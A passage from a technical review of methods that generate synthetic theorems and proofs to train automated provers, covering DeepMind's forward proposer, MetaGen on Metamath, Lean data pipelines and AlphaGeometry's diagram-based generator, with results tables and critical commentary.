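Accuracy on generated theorems was a poor guide to which network would solve more human problems. On held-out generated theorems, the graph network classified clauses more accurately than the small network in nine of the ten axiom sets, yet it solved 30 fewer human problems. Speed is a likely reason, since the graph network made the prover about ten times slower than the small network did and about 1,600 times slower than the basic prover. The graph network usually needed fewer clauses to find a proof, but with a five-minute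 limit that did not make up for the time spent on each one. The small network also slowed the prover, but its searches generated on average 21 times fewer clauses than the basic prover's.

### Generated theorems against human ones

Aygün and colleagues also trained the same networks on human-written problems. They ran the basic prover on the TPTP theorems, labelled the clauses from its 255 successes in the same way and trained on those. They then tested the networks on the 351 theorems the basic prover had not solved.

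| Training data | Small network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Generated theorems | 77 | 53 |
| Human-written theorems | 45 | 45 |

Training on generated theorems worked better than training on human-written ones with both networks, but the amounts of data were very unequal. Each network trained on generated data had up to 25,000 theorems. The 255 human-written theorems were divided among ten axiom sets, which left six for one of the field theory sets and four each for group theory, number theory and knowledge representation. There were also too few human-written theorems to set some aside for validation, which was used to stop training on generated theorems before the networks overfitted.

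Across the separate axiom sets, having more human proofs did not consistently favor human training over generated training. In knowledge representation, training on four human proofs solved no new problems, whereas training on generated theorems solved eight. But in the field theory set with six human proofs, the small network solved 21 new problems after training on those six and 17 after training on generated theorems. The geometry sets GEO6 and GEO8 had the most human proofs, 78 each. On these sets, the graph network solved 30 new problems with human training and two with generated training, while the small network on GEO8 solved 5 with human training and 22 with generated training. GEO8 accounts for more than half of the small network's overall advantage from generated training, and it is also the set used to tune M. The totals may count some problems twice, because GEO6 and GEO8 each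 have 128 theorems but the 2021 paper merges them into a single domain with only 164.

The experiment therefore shows that, with axioms and only a few human proofs, training on thousands of generated theorems was usually better than training on the human proofs alone. It does not show that a generated theorem is as useful as a human one, because the team did not train on equal numbers of each. They also did not train on both together, which is what most people with a few human proofs would want to do.

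### A better proposer and a prover that trains on its own proofs

Firoiu and colleagues, largely the same team at DeepMind, revised both the generator and the training in 2021. The 2020 proposer had a tendency to produce enormous clauses, because a resolvent inherits the remaining literals of both its parents. The new version favours steps that give small clauses. It chooses a step that leads to a clause with s symbols with a probability proportional to

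exp(−s/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the selection favors shorter clauses. At T = 8, the value for GEO6 and GEO8, a clause is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with 16 more symbols. At infinite temperature, the choice is uniform, as it was in 2020.

T and the number of steps, N, had to be set for each axiom set. The ideal criterion would be the prover's success on human problems, but each trial would require training a new prover, and the team wanted settings that would suit problems they had not seen. They used three substitutes:

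- Size: the average theorem could have at most 64 symbols, on the reasoning that people tend to care about short statements.
- Difficulty: among the settings that met this limit, they chose the one whose theorems were hardest for E.
- Diversity: a sample of one million theorems had to contain at least 500,000 different ones. In practice this ruled out no setting that mattered.

The chosen values of N were 5, 10 and 15. Knowledge representation and one geometry set used only five steps, so for those axioms longer derivations either exceeded the size limit or gave theorems that were no harder for E to prove. More steps did not always make a better problem, as with AIPS's inequalities. Knowledge representation was also the only domain that kept the uniform choice.

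The change in training was probably just as important. In 2020, all the labels came from the basic prover, which was guided by clause size, so the network learned only from theorems that prover could already prove. Firoiu and colleagues' prover trains on its own proofs. Hundreds of copies of the prover draw new theorems from the proposer, spend up to five minutes on each and send labelled clauses from successful attempts to a shared store. A learner updates the network from this store, and the copies fetch the latest version every minute. As the network improves, the prover proves harder theorems, which become training data. At the start, when the network's scores are uninformative, the size term in the cost function keeps the search working like the basic prover's.

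The size term also has less weight than before, with a ratio of 64 to 1 between probability and size. A transformer replaces the graph network. It receives each clause as a tree, with a fixed code for every symbol name, so it can learn facts about particular symbols, for instance that a certain predicate rarely leads to a proof.

These changes, made all at once and with much more computing power, produced the rise from 42% to 72% on TPTP described earlier. The transformer's training used 1,024 copies of the prover and 32 of Google's AI processors for two days. No experiment removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the better proposer contributed. E with its human-designed heuristics remained ahead, having solved 87% of the same number of problems under the same time limit in the 2020 test.

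On generated problems, however, the transformer outperformed E. This comparison favors the transformer because the team had chosen the proposer's settings to make its theorems hard for E.

Comparing the two networks provides better evidence that the skill was general. The transformer has far more capacity than the small network and might have used it to memorise peculiarities of the proposer's theorems. If it had, its lead on generated problems should have shrunk or vanished on TPTP. Results varied between axiom sets, but overall its lead was similar on both kinds of problem, and it needed about a tenth as many search steps as the small network. Firoiu and colleagues conclude that a prover can learn useful heuristics even from their simple proposer's theorems. Another four days of training did not improve the small network, which is unsurprising given how little of each clause it receives.

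### Replacing the proposer with the prover's own searches

By the end of 2021, Aygün and colleagues had stopped using a separate generator. They wrote in their 2021 paper that generated theorems can differ so much from the target problems that transfer becomes difficult. They kept the central idea that any derived clause is a theorem with a known proof, but took the clauses from the prover's own attempts to prove human-written conjectures.

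Suppose a proof attempt fails after deriving thousands of clauses. The program picks one of these clauses and treats it in hindsight as the goal. The clauses that led to it become positive examples, and the others become negative ones. The network can therefore learn even if the prover has never finished a proof. Since there are so many possible examples, the program samples them with a preference for small goals, which are closer to the empty clause.

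The team trained for seven days on 1,116 TPTP conjectures in 20 domains:

| Prover | Conjectures proved |
|---|---|
| Basic prover | 490 |
| Trained only on its completed proofs | 753 |
| Trained with hindsight goals as well | 949 |
| E, one hour per problem | 935 |
| E, seven days per problem | 972 |

Two thirds of the gain from hindsight goals came from field theory, where the number of problems proved rose from 20 to 152 out of 278. The basic prover had proved only 15 of the 278, too few for ordinary training to get started.

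This system fails the deletion test from the start of the report, because without human-written conjectures it would have no searches to learn from. Its score counts every conjecture proved during training on those same conjectures, so it doesn't measure transfer. The group never compared hindsight goals with the forward proposer on equal terms. Hindsight is a strong option when the target conjectures are available without proofs, but the forward proposer can still be used when there are only axioms.

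### Transfer within one set of axioms

In both versions of the forward proposer, each network is trained on one axiom set and then tested on human-written problems that use the same axioms and symbols. The results show transfer from random theorems to human ones within a domain, but they do not show whether a network trained on geometry would be of any use in set theory.

Recent work on Vampire gives reasons for doubt. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, added a clause-scoring network to Vampire and trained it on the prover's own successful proofs of TPTP problems. The trained prover solved 20% more unseen problems than the standard strategy it started from. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, then trained such networks on four large problem collections: TPTP and exports from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. Each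 network helped greatly on its own collection. The number of problems Vampire solved rose from 8,511 to 10,864 out of 15,500 on TPTP, and doubled on held-out Mizar problems.

On the other collections, however, the networks got worse as training went on, until they generally did worse than Vampire without a network. The TPTP network initially helped on Mizar problems, but the advantage disappeared when the team retrained it without the 1,840 TPTP problems exported from Mizar. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the networks mostly learn to handle how each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days did almost as well as the four networks trained on one collection each.

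All of this training used human-written problems, so it does not test generated data directly. But if the encoding matters this much, a generator that starts from the exact axioms of the target domain has an advantage, because its theorems automatically have the right symbols and form. A builder would also probably need to generate new data and retrain for each new set of axioms, or train on all of them together.

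### Saturation as a source of reasoning tasks

A saturation prover can also generate theorems, because without a conjecture to refute it keeps deriving consequences of the axioms until time runs out. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, ran E this way on TPTP axioms to make tasks for language models. E records the parents of every clause, so its output is one large derivation graph. Quesnel and Sileo argue that the forward proposer's random chains don't guarantee complex or varied theorems, whereas saturation explores the consequences systematically. In practice, the number of clauses grows so quickly that the time limit cuts this exploration short. E also supports equality, unlike the DeepMind team's provers.

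Most of the derived clauses are trivial or clumsy, so a program called AGInTRater scores them for interest and the pipeline keeps the best. It then turns parts of the graph into three kinds of task, and Vampire checks the logic:

- Entailment: the model gets a theorem and a few premises and must answer whether the premises are enough to prove it. The pipeline has added, removed or replaced some of the premises at random.
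- Premise selection: the model must find the smallest sufficient set of premises in a list that also contains irrelevant ones.
- Proof reconstruction: the model gets all the clauses of a proof in random order and must name the two parents of each derived clause.

In one of their entailment problems, the theorem to prove is that if a set X lies inside Y, then X has nothing in common with Y's complement. Two of the four premises are irrelevant. Under the other two, an element shared by X and Y's complement would be outside Y, but would also be in Y if X lies inside Y. So when X lies inside Y, no such element can exist, and the correct answer is "true".

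Quesnel and Sileo tested three OpenAI models from 2025 on 3,000 problems from five fields, with no worked examples and with reasoning effort set to low. The difficulty levels combine longer proofs with more distracting or altered premises. These are average scores over all the tasks:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65% | 72% | 93% |
| Medium | 38% | 48% | 68% |
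| Hard | 29% | 37% | 54% |
| Very hard | 35% | 41% | 44% |

Scores fell sharply from easy to hard, but both smaller models did slightly better on the hardest level, which does not fit the steady decline Quesnel and Sileo describe. The averages at that level are hard to interpret because they include true-or-false questions, which a model can often get right by guessing. Reconstruction was the hardest task, and the smaller models failed it almost completely.

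Quesnel and Sileo go further and attribute the failures on reconstruction to a basic limit of the models' architecture, but a result in their own appendix contradicts this. They gave four leading models about 15 minutes each to reconstruct a topology proof with 16 clauses. DeepSeek V3.1 gave correct parents for five of the nine derived clauses and left out the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 found much of the structure but made some errors. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, identified all 18 links correctly. One proof is too few to measure GPT-5's reliability, but it shows that the architecture did not make the task impossible. The low-effort setting may explain much of the poor performance in the main test.

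The 2025 experiments tested models but did not train any. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) included the entailment and reconstruction tasks in a collection of 28 kinds of generated problem, alongside planning, grammar, equations and others. They trained models with 56 and 68 million parameters, very small by current standards, on 500 million tokens of ordinary text plus varying amounts of generated data. The generated data made the models assign higher probability to the correct answers in a separate set of reasoning tests, and did not harm their modelling of ordinary text. The best mixture had about one generated token for every two ordinary ones. Lacombe and colleagues did not test the theorem-proving tasks separately from the other 26, so it is unknown how much the TPTP axioms contributed to this improvement.

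## Training the generator to imitate human theorems

The forward proposer picks its inferences largely at random. Wang and Deng expected generated theorems to be better training material if they resembled human-written ones, so they gave their generator, MetaGen, neural networks that learn from human mathematics. They also built a version without the networks, and comparing the two shows how much the learning adds.

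### Substitution and proof trees

A Metamath theorem consists of an assertion and any number of hypotheses. Metamath's only inference rule is substitution, which replaces every occurrence of a variable with the same expression. For example, a + b = b + a can become 5 + 3 = 3 + 5. To use a theorem in a proof, one looks for a substitution that turns its hypotheses into expressions already proved. The same substitution turns the theorem's assertion into the next expression in the proof.

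One of Wang and Deng's examples uses a theorem that derives (A F C) = (B F C) from A = B, where F stands for an operation. Matching A = B to the expression 2 = (1 + 1) fixes A as 2 and B as (1 + 1). C and F do not occur in the hypothesis, so each can be replaced with any grammatical expression. If C is 2 and F is +, the result is (2 + 2) = ((1 + 1) + 2). A guide on Metamath's website explains a nearly identical step from the proof of 2 + 2 = 4. According to the guide, the proof's writer had to make intelligent guesses about which theorem to use and what to substitute for its free variables.

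A complete proof forms a tree, with the assertion at the root and the hypotheses at the leaves. Metamath's *Theorem 3eqtri* is a small example. It derives A = D from three hypotheses by using the same theorem twice, namely that X = Y and Y = Z give X = Z:

- A = D, from A = B and B = D
  - A = B, a hypothesis
  - B = D, from B = C and C = D
    - B = C, a hypothesis
    - C = D, a hypothesis

Any expression in the tree, together with everything below it, is also a proof. For instance, the branch under B = D proves B = D from B = C and C = D.

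### How MetaGen builds a theorem

MetaGen starts with a pool of proof trees. It adds every subtree of every human proof it has, so 3eqtri would contribute five: the three hypotheses, the branch for B = D and the whole tree. When MetaGen has only the statement of a theorem, it adds each hypothesis as a tree with a single node. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a theorem from the human library, favouring those that human proofs use often.
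2. It takes the theorem's hypotheses one at a time. For each, it finds the trees in the pool whose roots the hypothesis can match by substitution, and chooses one. The match fixes the variables in that hypothesis. If no tree fits, MetaGen returns to step 1.
3. It chooses expressions for any variables that occur only in the assertion.
4. It grafts the chosen trees onto the new step, so that their roots take the place of its hypotheses. The leaves of those trees become the hypotheses of the new theorem, and the combined tree joins the pool.

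Suppose MetaGen picks the theorem used in 3eqtri and matches the hypothesis X = Y to the root of a tree that proves (2 + 2) = ((1 + 1) + 2). The remaining hypothesis becomes ((1 + 1) + 2) = Z, so only trees whose roots have (1 + 1) + 2 on the left side will fit. If the pool contains a proof of ((1 + 1) + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)), MetaGen can graft both trees and obtain a full proof of (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)).

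In the learned versions, a relevance network chooses among up to 2,000 candidate trees in step 2 by scoring them, and a substitution network writes the missing expressions in step 3.

MetaGen adds new theorems to the pool as trees but never picks one in step 1. Wang and Deng did this to keep the generated proofs close to human ones, which cite only theorems from the library. As a result, a useful generated theorem can never become a lemma that later proofs cite in one line. Work on human proofs suggests that such lemmas have some value. *REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to find reusable theorems inside Metamath proofs, and it extracted 16 that the library lacked. After the team rewrote the library to use them, each appeared 733.5 times on average, and a prover trained on the rewritten proofs solved more test theorems.

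### Keeping false hypotheses out

If MetaGen could substitute any expression, it could turn the hypothesis A = B into 1 = 2 and produce theorems such as "if 1 = 2, then (1 + 3) = (2 + 3)". This theorem is valid, but so is every other statement that begins "if 1 = 2", because anything follows from a falsehood. A prover can learn little from such vacuous theorems.

The matching rule in step 2 is meant to keep out hypotheses such as 1 = 2. Each hypothesis must become identical to a whole expression in an existing proof tree, so 1 = 2 can enter only if some existing proof already contains it.

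However, the rule checks each hypothesis separately, so grafting can combine two that conflict. Suppose one tree derives x = 1 from x² = 1 and x > 0. Grafting on a proof that x³ > 0 implies x > 0 gives the sensible theorem that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1. Grafting on a proof that x = 5 implies x > 0 gives a vacuous theorem, because no number satisfies both x² = 1 and x = 5. Wang and Deng see no easy way to filter out vacuous theorems, since checking whether a set of hypotheses is consistent can be as hard as proving theorems in general. They kept grafting because much interesting mathematics comes from combining hypotheses, but they do not report how many of the generated theorems are vacuous. The forward proposer avoids the problem because its theorems have no hypotheses beyond the axioms.

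### Random choice, imitation and reward

Wang and Deng compared four versions of MetaGen, which differ in how they choose trees and expressions:

- The random version has no networks. It chooses at random among the trees that fit and fills the remaining variables at random.
- The imitation version learns from human proofs by behaviour cloning. For each human proof step, the relevance network learns to pick the subtree that the human proof used over ten random alternatives, and the substitution network learns to write the expressions that the person chose.
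- The language-model version needs human theorem statements but no proofs. A small language model learns what human statements look like, and the generator receives a higher reward for theorems that this model finds more probable.
- The discriminator version also needs only statements. A discriminator is a network that tries to tell human theorems from generated ones, and the generator earns its reward by fooling it. The discriminator first trains on 300,000 theorems from the random version, then continues to train on the generator's latest output.

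The last two versions use reinforcement learning. The generator gets a score for every theorem it produces, whereas a prover learns little until it finds proofs.

### Results on set.mm

Wang and Deng used the generated theorems to train Holophrasm, a Metamath prover that Whalen built in 2016. It searches backward from the goal with Monte Carlo tree search and uses three networks: one picks a library theorem, one fills in its variables, and one estimates how promising a goal is. Wang and Deng trained the first two on human and generated proofs, but the third on human proofs only. They do not explain how they handled the third network when there were no human proofs.

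The test set was 2,720 theorems from set.mm. The prover made three attempts at each, with a limit of five minutes per attempt.

| Human proofs in training | Generated theorems | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (untrained networks) | 219 |
| None | None (text-matching baseline) | 312 |
| None | 300,000, random | 346 |
| None | 300,000, language-model reward | 351 |
| None | 300,000, discriminator reward | 357 |
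| 2,179 (10%) | None | 454 |
| 2,179 (10%) | 1 million, random | 457 |
| 2,179 (10%) | 1 million, imitation | 472 |
| 4,358 (20%) | None | 476 |
| 21,786 (100%) | None | 557 |
| 21,786 (100%) | 10 million, random | 565 |
| 21,786 (100%) | 10 million, imitation | 600 |

The text-matching baseline replaces Holophrasm's trained networks with simpler tools. It picks the library theorem that shares the most distinctive symbols with the goal and fills in variables with a language model trained on human theorem statements. The best prover in this setting proves 138 more theorems than the untrained prover, but 93 of those 138 need no generated proofs, so the baseline is a fairer comparison than the untrained prover.

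Without human proofs, a prover trained on randomly generated theorems proved 34 more theorems than the baseline, and the discriminator's reward added 11 more. Wang and Deng give only one result per setting, so a difference of 11 out of 2,720 may be no larger than the variation between training runs. The discriminator also made little difference to the network that picks library theorems. That network's first choice matched the human proof 24.2% of the time after training on random theorems and 25.1% after training on theorems from the discriminator version.

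With human proofs, the pattern reversed. Random theorems added only 3 and 8 to the number proved, while imitation added 18 and 43. This may be because random theorems mainly teach a prover how Metamath steps fit together, which it can learn from human proofs anyway. Imitation also guides the generator at every step, using the tree and expressions a person chose, whereas a reward depends only on the finished theorem.

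Human proofs were far more useful for training than generated ones. The prover did better with 2,179 human proofs than with 300,000 generated theorems, by 454 to 357. Adding a million theorems from the imitation version of the generator to those 2,179 proofs helped nearly as much as doubling the number of human proofs, so it took more than 450 generated theorems to roughly match one additional human proof.

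Part of the top score came from filtering. Wang and Deng removed training steps whose goal is a direct instance of a library theorem without hypotheses, because such a goal can be proved in one step. When they left these steps in, the prover with 10 million imitation theorems solved 574 problems instead of 600. Filtering therefore added 26 solved problems, compared with the 35 gained by using imitation instead of random generation.

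The samples Wang and Deng give from the imitation version vary in quality. One is (3 × 1) + (1 + 0) = 1 + 3. Another, which they consider fairly interesting, expresses sin(A + B) through complex exponentials, but it is only the standard formula for sin x with A + B in place of x.

The increase from 557 to 600 is a relative gain of 7.7%. One reviewer of Wang and Deng's paper was not convinced that it was more than luck on a single dataset. The final version includes a second dataset, iset.mm, a Metamath library for intuitionistic logic (which does not assume that every statement is either true or false). On this dataset, a million imitation theorems raised the score from 378 to 398 out of 903. Another reviewer called the original gain decent but pointed to improvements of 40% and 70% in other proof systems, where provers had repeatedly trained on their own proofs of existing theorems. Changing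 the network also helped more than adding MetaGen's data. GPT-f scored 29% without pretraining or generated proofs, compared with 22% for the best MetaGen-trained prover, although the two teams used different versions of the library and perhaps different time limits.

### What MetaGen needed from people

The setting without human proofs still depended on human theorems. Every step of a generated proof cites a theorem from the human library, and the pool starts with hypotheses that people wrote. The language model and the discriminator were also trained on human statements. Neither the result of 357 nor the random version's 346 therefore shows what axiom-only training can achieve.

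Wang and Deng split the theorems at random, so the library includes statements from the test set, which can appear in training as known facts that other proofs cite. They argue that this is standard practice and harmless, because seeing a statement does not reveal its proof. But to claim that a prover has never seen the test problems, one would need to split the library by date or by dependency.

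These results suggest that a builder with only axioms would do better to improve the generator's rules before training it to choose among them. Matching and grafting produced most of the gain without any learning, and rewarding theorems for looking human would require a collection of human statements. When human proofs are available, imitating them is clearly worthwhile. A generator could also learn from measures of a theorem's worth other than its resemblance to human theorems.

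*ATG* (2024) comes closer to testing whether a learned generator could rebuild the library. This benchmark divides Metamath theorems into axioms, a library and a set of problems, based on the depth of their proofs. The task is to generate the missing library theorems and use them to prove the problems. Good generated theorems helped prove the problems, but the language models had trouble producing advanced theorems like those written by people.

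### Mutating and exploring Lean's library

Later pipelines apply the same idea to mathlib, which is much larger than the version of set.mm that MetaGen used. They start with a human theorem and change it, usually without training the generator to imitate human theorems.

Alchemy, a 2024 pipeline, makes new theorems from existing ones. It finds library theorems that let it replace part of a statement with an equivalent expression, or a hypothesis with a condition that implies it. It proves each new theorem by recovering the original statement and then reusing the original proof. Alchemy expanded about 110,000 mathlib theorems into about 6 million. Training on them raised success rates by about 5 percentage points on held-out mathlib theorems and by about 2.5 points, or roughly six problems, on miniF2F.

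In *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, Yin and Gao (2025) obtained new theorems from the intermediate states of proofs. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which changes the current goal. For example, a proof of a · b · c = b · (a · c) can start with a tactic that swaps a and b, which changes the goal to b · a · c = b · (a · c). This new goal is also a theorem, and the rest of the proof proves it.

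Yin and Gao's program, LeanNavigator, starts from a mathlib theorem and tries up to 200 tactics on every state it reaches, for at most 30 minutes or 200,000 changes of state. It keeps every state for which it has found a proof of eight tactics or fewer. Over 28 days it produced 4.7 million theorems. Some are just the original theorem rewritten. In one example, two tactics complicate a fact about inverses in a group, and the proof of the resulting theorem begins by undoing them.

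A model trained on this data solved 39 of 117 problems from a Lean tutorial, compared with 30 for ReProver, an earlier Lean prover trained on mathlib's own proofs. On miniF2F, it solved 104 of 493 problems, compared with ReProver's 99. A smaller model trained on the same data did worse than ReProver on both, solving 25 and 52. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the models also differ in design. ReProver reads and writes text one byte at a time, which is slow, and each prover had only two minutes per problem.

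Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *QDTSynth*, provide a better-controlled comparison, because they trained the same three language models on theorems from several generators. These are the scores on the miniF2F test set:

| Training data | Mathstral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib only | 31.97% | 25.82% | 23.36% |
| Mathlib and exhaustive search | 31.15% | 25.82% | 29.51% |
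| Mathlib and MCTS | 32.79% | 27.05% | 30.33% |
| Mathlib and MCTS with learned networks | 33.20% | 28.69% | 30.33% |
| Mathlib and QDTSynth | 36.89% | 32.79% | 35.25% |

Theorems from exhaustive search helped one model considerably, made no difference to another and slightly harmed the third. The learned networks, which steer the search towards states likely to yield new statements, improved on plain MCTS by at most 1.6 points. Learned steering had a similarly small effect in MetaGen without human proofs, although the networks here aim at novelty instead of resemblance to human theorems.

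QDTSynth gained another 3.7 to 4.9 points by discouraging repeated tactics, discarding near-duplicates and having the language model grade each theorem and proof. With Mathstral, removing the grading lowered the score by 2 points, and removing the check for near-duplicates lowered it by 1.2. QDTSynth started from competition problems as well as mathlib theorems, so some of its data may have resembled the test problems.

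Language models can also write new statements. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used one to write 12,289 conjectures based on 40 mathlib files. Of these, 3,776 were valid Lean statements that aesop, one of Lean's automatic proof commands, could not prove. Like Minimo's conjectures, they come without proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses mutation: it translates existing mathematics problems into Lean, then systematically alters the translations to produce more training data than Lean could check item by item.

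## Generating geometry problems from random diagrams

Alchemy, LeanNavigator and QDTSynth all need human theorems to start from, whereas AlphaGeometry's generator starts from random diagrams. Unlike the forward proposer, it can also produce proofs that use auxiliary constructions, which are objects absent from the problem. For example, one can prove that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles by marking the midpoint of the base and comparing the two halves of the triangle. The problem doesn't mention a midpoint, and a prover could add any of infinitely many other points instead. Since 1959, geometry programs had relied on hand-written templates and rules of thumb to choose what to add. Trinh and colleagues trained a network to make this choice, using only generated proofs.

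### Drawing a diagram that can exist

The generator builds each diagram one object at a time, picking at random from the constructions that the current diagram allows. Some constructions place a point in a fixed relation to earlier points, such as the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Others also take a number, as in "construct X so that angle ABX equals α".

Premises chosen freely would often contradict each other. For example, AB = AC and ∠ABC = 90° are each possible, but together they would give triangle ABC two right angles. MetaGen can have this problem whenever it combines hypotheses. If the generator has drawn a diagram that satisfies its premises, they cannot contradict each other.

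Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry's language allows at most two conditions per point. Each new point is then the intersection of two lines or circles that are already fixed. A step can still fail, for instance if two circles do not meet. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently rebuilt the pipeline in *GenesisGeo*. Before each step, their generator checks that the objects it needs exist and that it can find coordinates for the result.

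Trinh and colleagues illustrate the process with the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. A diagram for it, with one spare point added, takes five steps:

1. Draw a triangle ABC.
2. Place H so that BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB.
3. Place D where line BH meets AC.
4. Place E where line CH meets AB.
5. Place M at the midpoint of BC.

### Deriving everything that follows

A symbolic engine then computes the deductive closure of the diagram, which is everything it can derive from the construction. AlphaGeometry's language has only nine kinds of statement, such as that two lines are parallel, four points lie on a circle, or two angles are equal. The engine adds no new points, so there are finitely many statements to find and the process eventually stops.

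One part of the engine, the deductive database, applies if-then rules about geometry. One rule is that if ∠APB = ∠AQB, then A, B, P and Q lie on a circle. In the example, ∠BDC and ∠BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on a circle. ∠ADH and ∠AEH are right angles too, so A, D, E and H lie on a second circle. The converse rule then gives ∠EDB = ∠ECB in the first circle and ∠EAH = ∠EDH in the second.

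The other part does algebra. It represents each line by its direction, the angle it makes with the horizontal, so that an angle between two lines becomes a difference. E lies on AB and D lies on BH, so the facts above become:

- dir(AH) − dir(AB) = dir(BH) − dir(DE)
- dir(BH) − dir(DE) = dir(BC) − dir(CH)
- dir(CH) − dir(AB) = 90°

Adding the first two equations eliminates BH and DE and leaves dir(AH) − dir(AB) = dir(BC) − dir(CH). This rearranges to dir(AH) − dir(BC) = dir(AB) − dir(CH). By the third equation, the right-hand side is a right angle, so HA ⊥ BC.

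The engine handles all such equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. It takes logarithms to make equations between ratios of lengths linear, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The two parts take turns, each working from the other's results, until neither finds anything new. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

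The forward proposer, by contrast, follows one random chain of inferences and keeps only its last statement. Trinh and colleagues consider the broader exploration necessary to find minimal proofs and premises.

### Tracing a fact back to its premises

Any fact in the closure can become a theorem. The example yields HA ⊥ BC, but also MD = ME, because D and E lie on the circle with diameter BC and M is its centre. To find which parts of the diagram a fact depends on, the generator uses traceback, which goes from the fact to the statements that produced it, then to the statements that produced those, until it reaches the original constructions. Traceback from HA ⊥ BC reaches every point except M, so M is left out of the problem.

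This is difficult because a fact can have several derivations. Suppose the engine has found that a = b, b = c, c = d and a = d. The last equality is available directly, but it also follows from the first three, and deriving it that way might bring in points unrelated to the theorem. For equalities, traceback looks for the shortest chain. For points on a common line or circle, finding the smallest set of supporting facts is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the program uses a good approximation.

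For algebra, traceback looks for the smallest combination of equations that gives the result. Trinh and colleagues use the following equations to illustrate elimination. The letters could stand for the logarithms of five lengths:

- a − b = b − c
- d − c = a − d
- b − c = c − e

Adding the first two equations gives 2b = 2d, so elimination can derive b = d without the third. Traceback can therefore discard the third equation and any points needed only for it.

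Dividing both sides of an equation by two is valid for lengths but not for directions, because directions repeat every 180°. If b and d were directions, 2b = 2d would mean that the two lines are parallel or perpendicular, and an engine would need the diagram's coordinates to tell which. In AlphaGeometry's environment, every proof step must pass a numerical check as well as a logical one.

Traceback can also find unnecessary premises in problems written by people. In AlphaGeometry's proof of a problem from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), traceback never reached the premise that a certain point is the midpoint of a side, so the formal version of the theorem holds without that condition.

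### Turning premises into auxiliary constructions

After traceback, D and E are still among the premises of HA ⊥ BC. If they stayed there, the problem statement would include the two points that make the problem easy. But A, B, C and H can be drawn without them, so the generator moves D and E from the premises to the start of the proof. The problem is now to prove that HA ⊥ BC, given a triangle ABC and a point H with BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB, and the proof begins by constructing D and E. A network trained on such examples learns to construct points that are not in the problem statement.

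A point is auxiliary if the objects in the conclusion can be constructed without it. A point that the conclusion doesn't mention may still be needed. For example, let G be the centroid of triangle ABC, the point where its medians meet. The theorem that A, G and M lie on a line doesn't mention B or C, but they have to stay in the problem because G and M depend on them. The same point can be auxiliary in one theorem and given in another. D and E are part of the problem when the theorem is MD = ME.

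A prover has to guess in advance which auxiliary points to add, whereas the generator places points at random and then identifies which ones were useful for which theorem.

### Pruning and removing duplicates

Some auxiliary points that survive traceback are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues explain that the engine looks for the shortest derivation, which may use a point that a longer one would avoid. AlphaGeometry's generator therefore tries deleting each subset of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine each time to check whether the conclusion still follows.

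In the example, either D or E can go. With D alone, triangles ADB and HDC are similar, which makes triangles ADH and BDC similar too, and HA ⊥ BC follows from their equal angles. With neither point, AlphaGeometry's engine gets stuck. The example changes as follows:

| Stage | Points in the problem | Points constructed in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Random diagram | A, B, C, H, D, E, M | none |
| After traceback | A, B, C, H, D, E | none |
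| After moving auxiliary points | A, B, C, H | D, E |
| After pruning | A, B, C, H | D |

An engine's rules determine whether a theorem needs an extra point. The engine of Zhu and colleagues has the theorem about altitudes as a built-in rule, so it can prove HA ⊥ BC in one step. Improving the engine therefore changes which generated problems count as needing a construction, so the builder should generate the training data again.

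Trying every subset soon becomes too slow. Ten auxiliary points have 1,024 subsets, and each one requires a new run of the engine. For AlphaGeometry2, the successor system, Chervonyi and colleagues switched to deleting points one at a time, starting with those that no other point depends on. Ten points then need only ten runs. No single point in the resulting set can be removed, but a smaller set may exist. For example, if either X alone or Y and Z together would be enough, deleting X first leaves two points instead of one. Zhu and colleagues used the same method and made it about five times faster by checking problems together when they share the same premises and auxiliary points.

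The closure also contains many facts that make poor problems. Zhu and colleagues discard trivial ones, such as AB = AB, and ones that restate a simpler fact, such as an angle of 0° between two lines, which only means that they are parallel. To detect duplicates, AlphaGeometry's generator rewrites each theorem in a standard form, with the terms in a fixed order, so that two versions of the same statement become identical.

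### The generated data

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours:

| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Sampled sets of premises | nearly 1 billion |
| Proofs | about 500 million |
| Unique theorems with proofs | 100 million |
| Of these, with auxiliary constructions | 9 million |

About four fifths of the proofs were duplicates, even though each processor used a different random seed. Only 9% of the unique theorems contained the auxiliary constructions that the team had built the pipeline to produce.

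Most of the theorems were also much easier than the test problems. Trinh and colleagues write that many of the proofs have more than 200 steps, but only about 0.05% of all the proofs, or roughly 50,000, are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem. The longest has 247 steps and only two auxiliary constructions. Zhu and colleagues' dataset contains only problems that need auxiliary constructions, and about 90% of these need just one extra point.

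However, proof length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Of the olympiad problems AlphaGeometry solved, the three on which human contestants scored lowest had its longest proofs. But among the easier problems, where contestants averaged more than 3.5 points out of 7, their scores had almost no correlation with proof length (−0.06).

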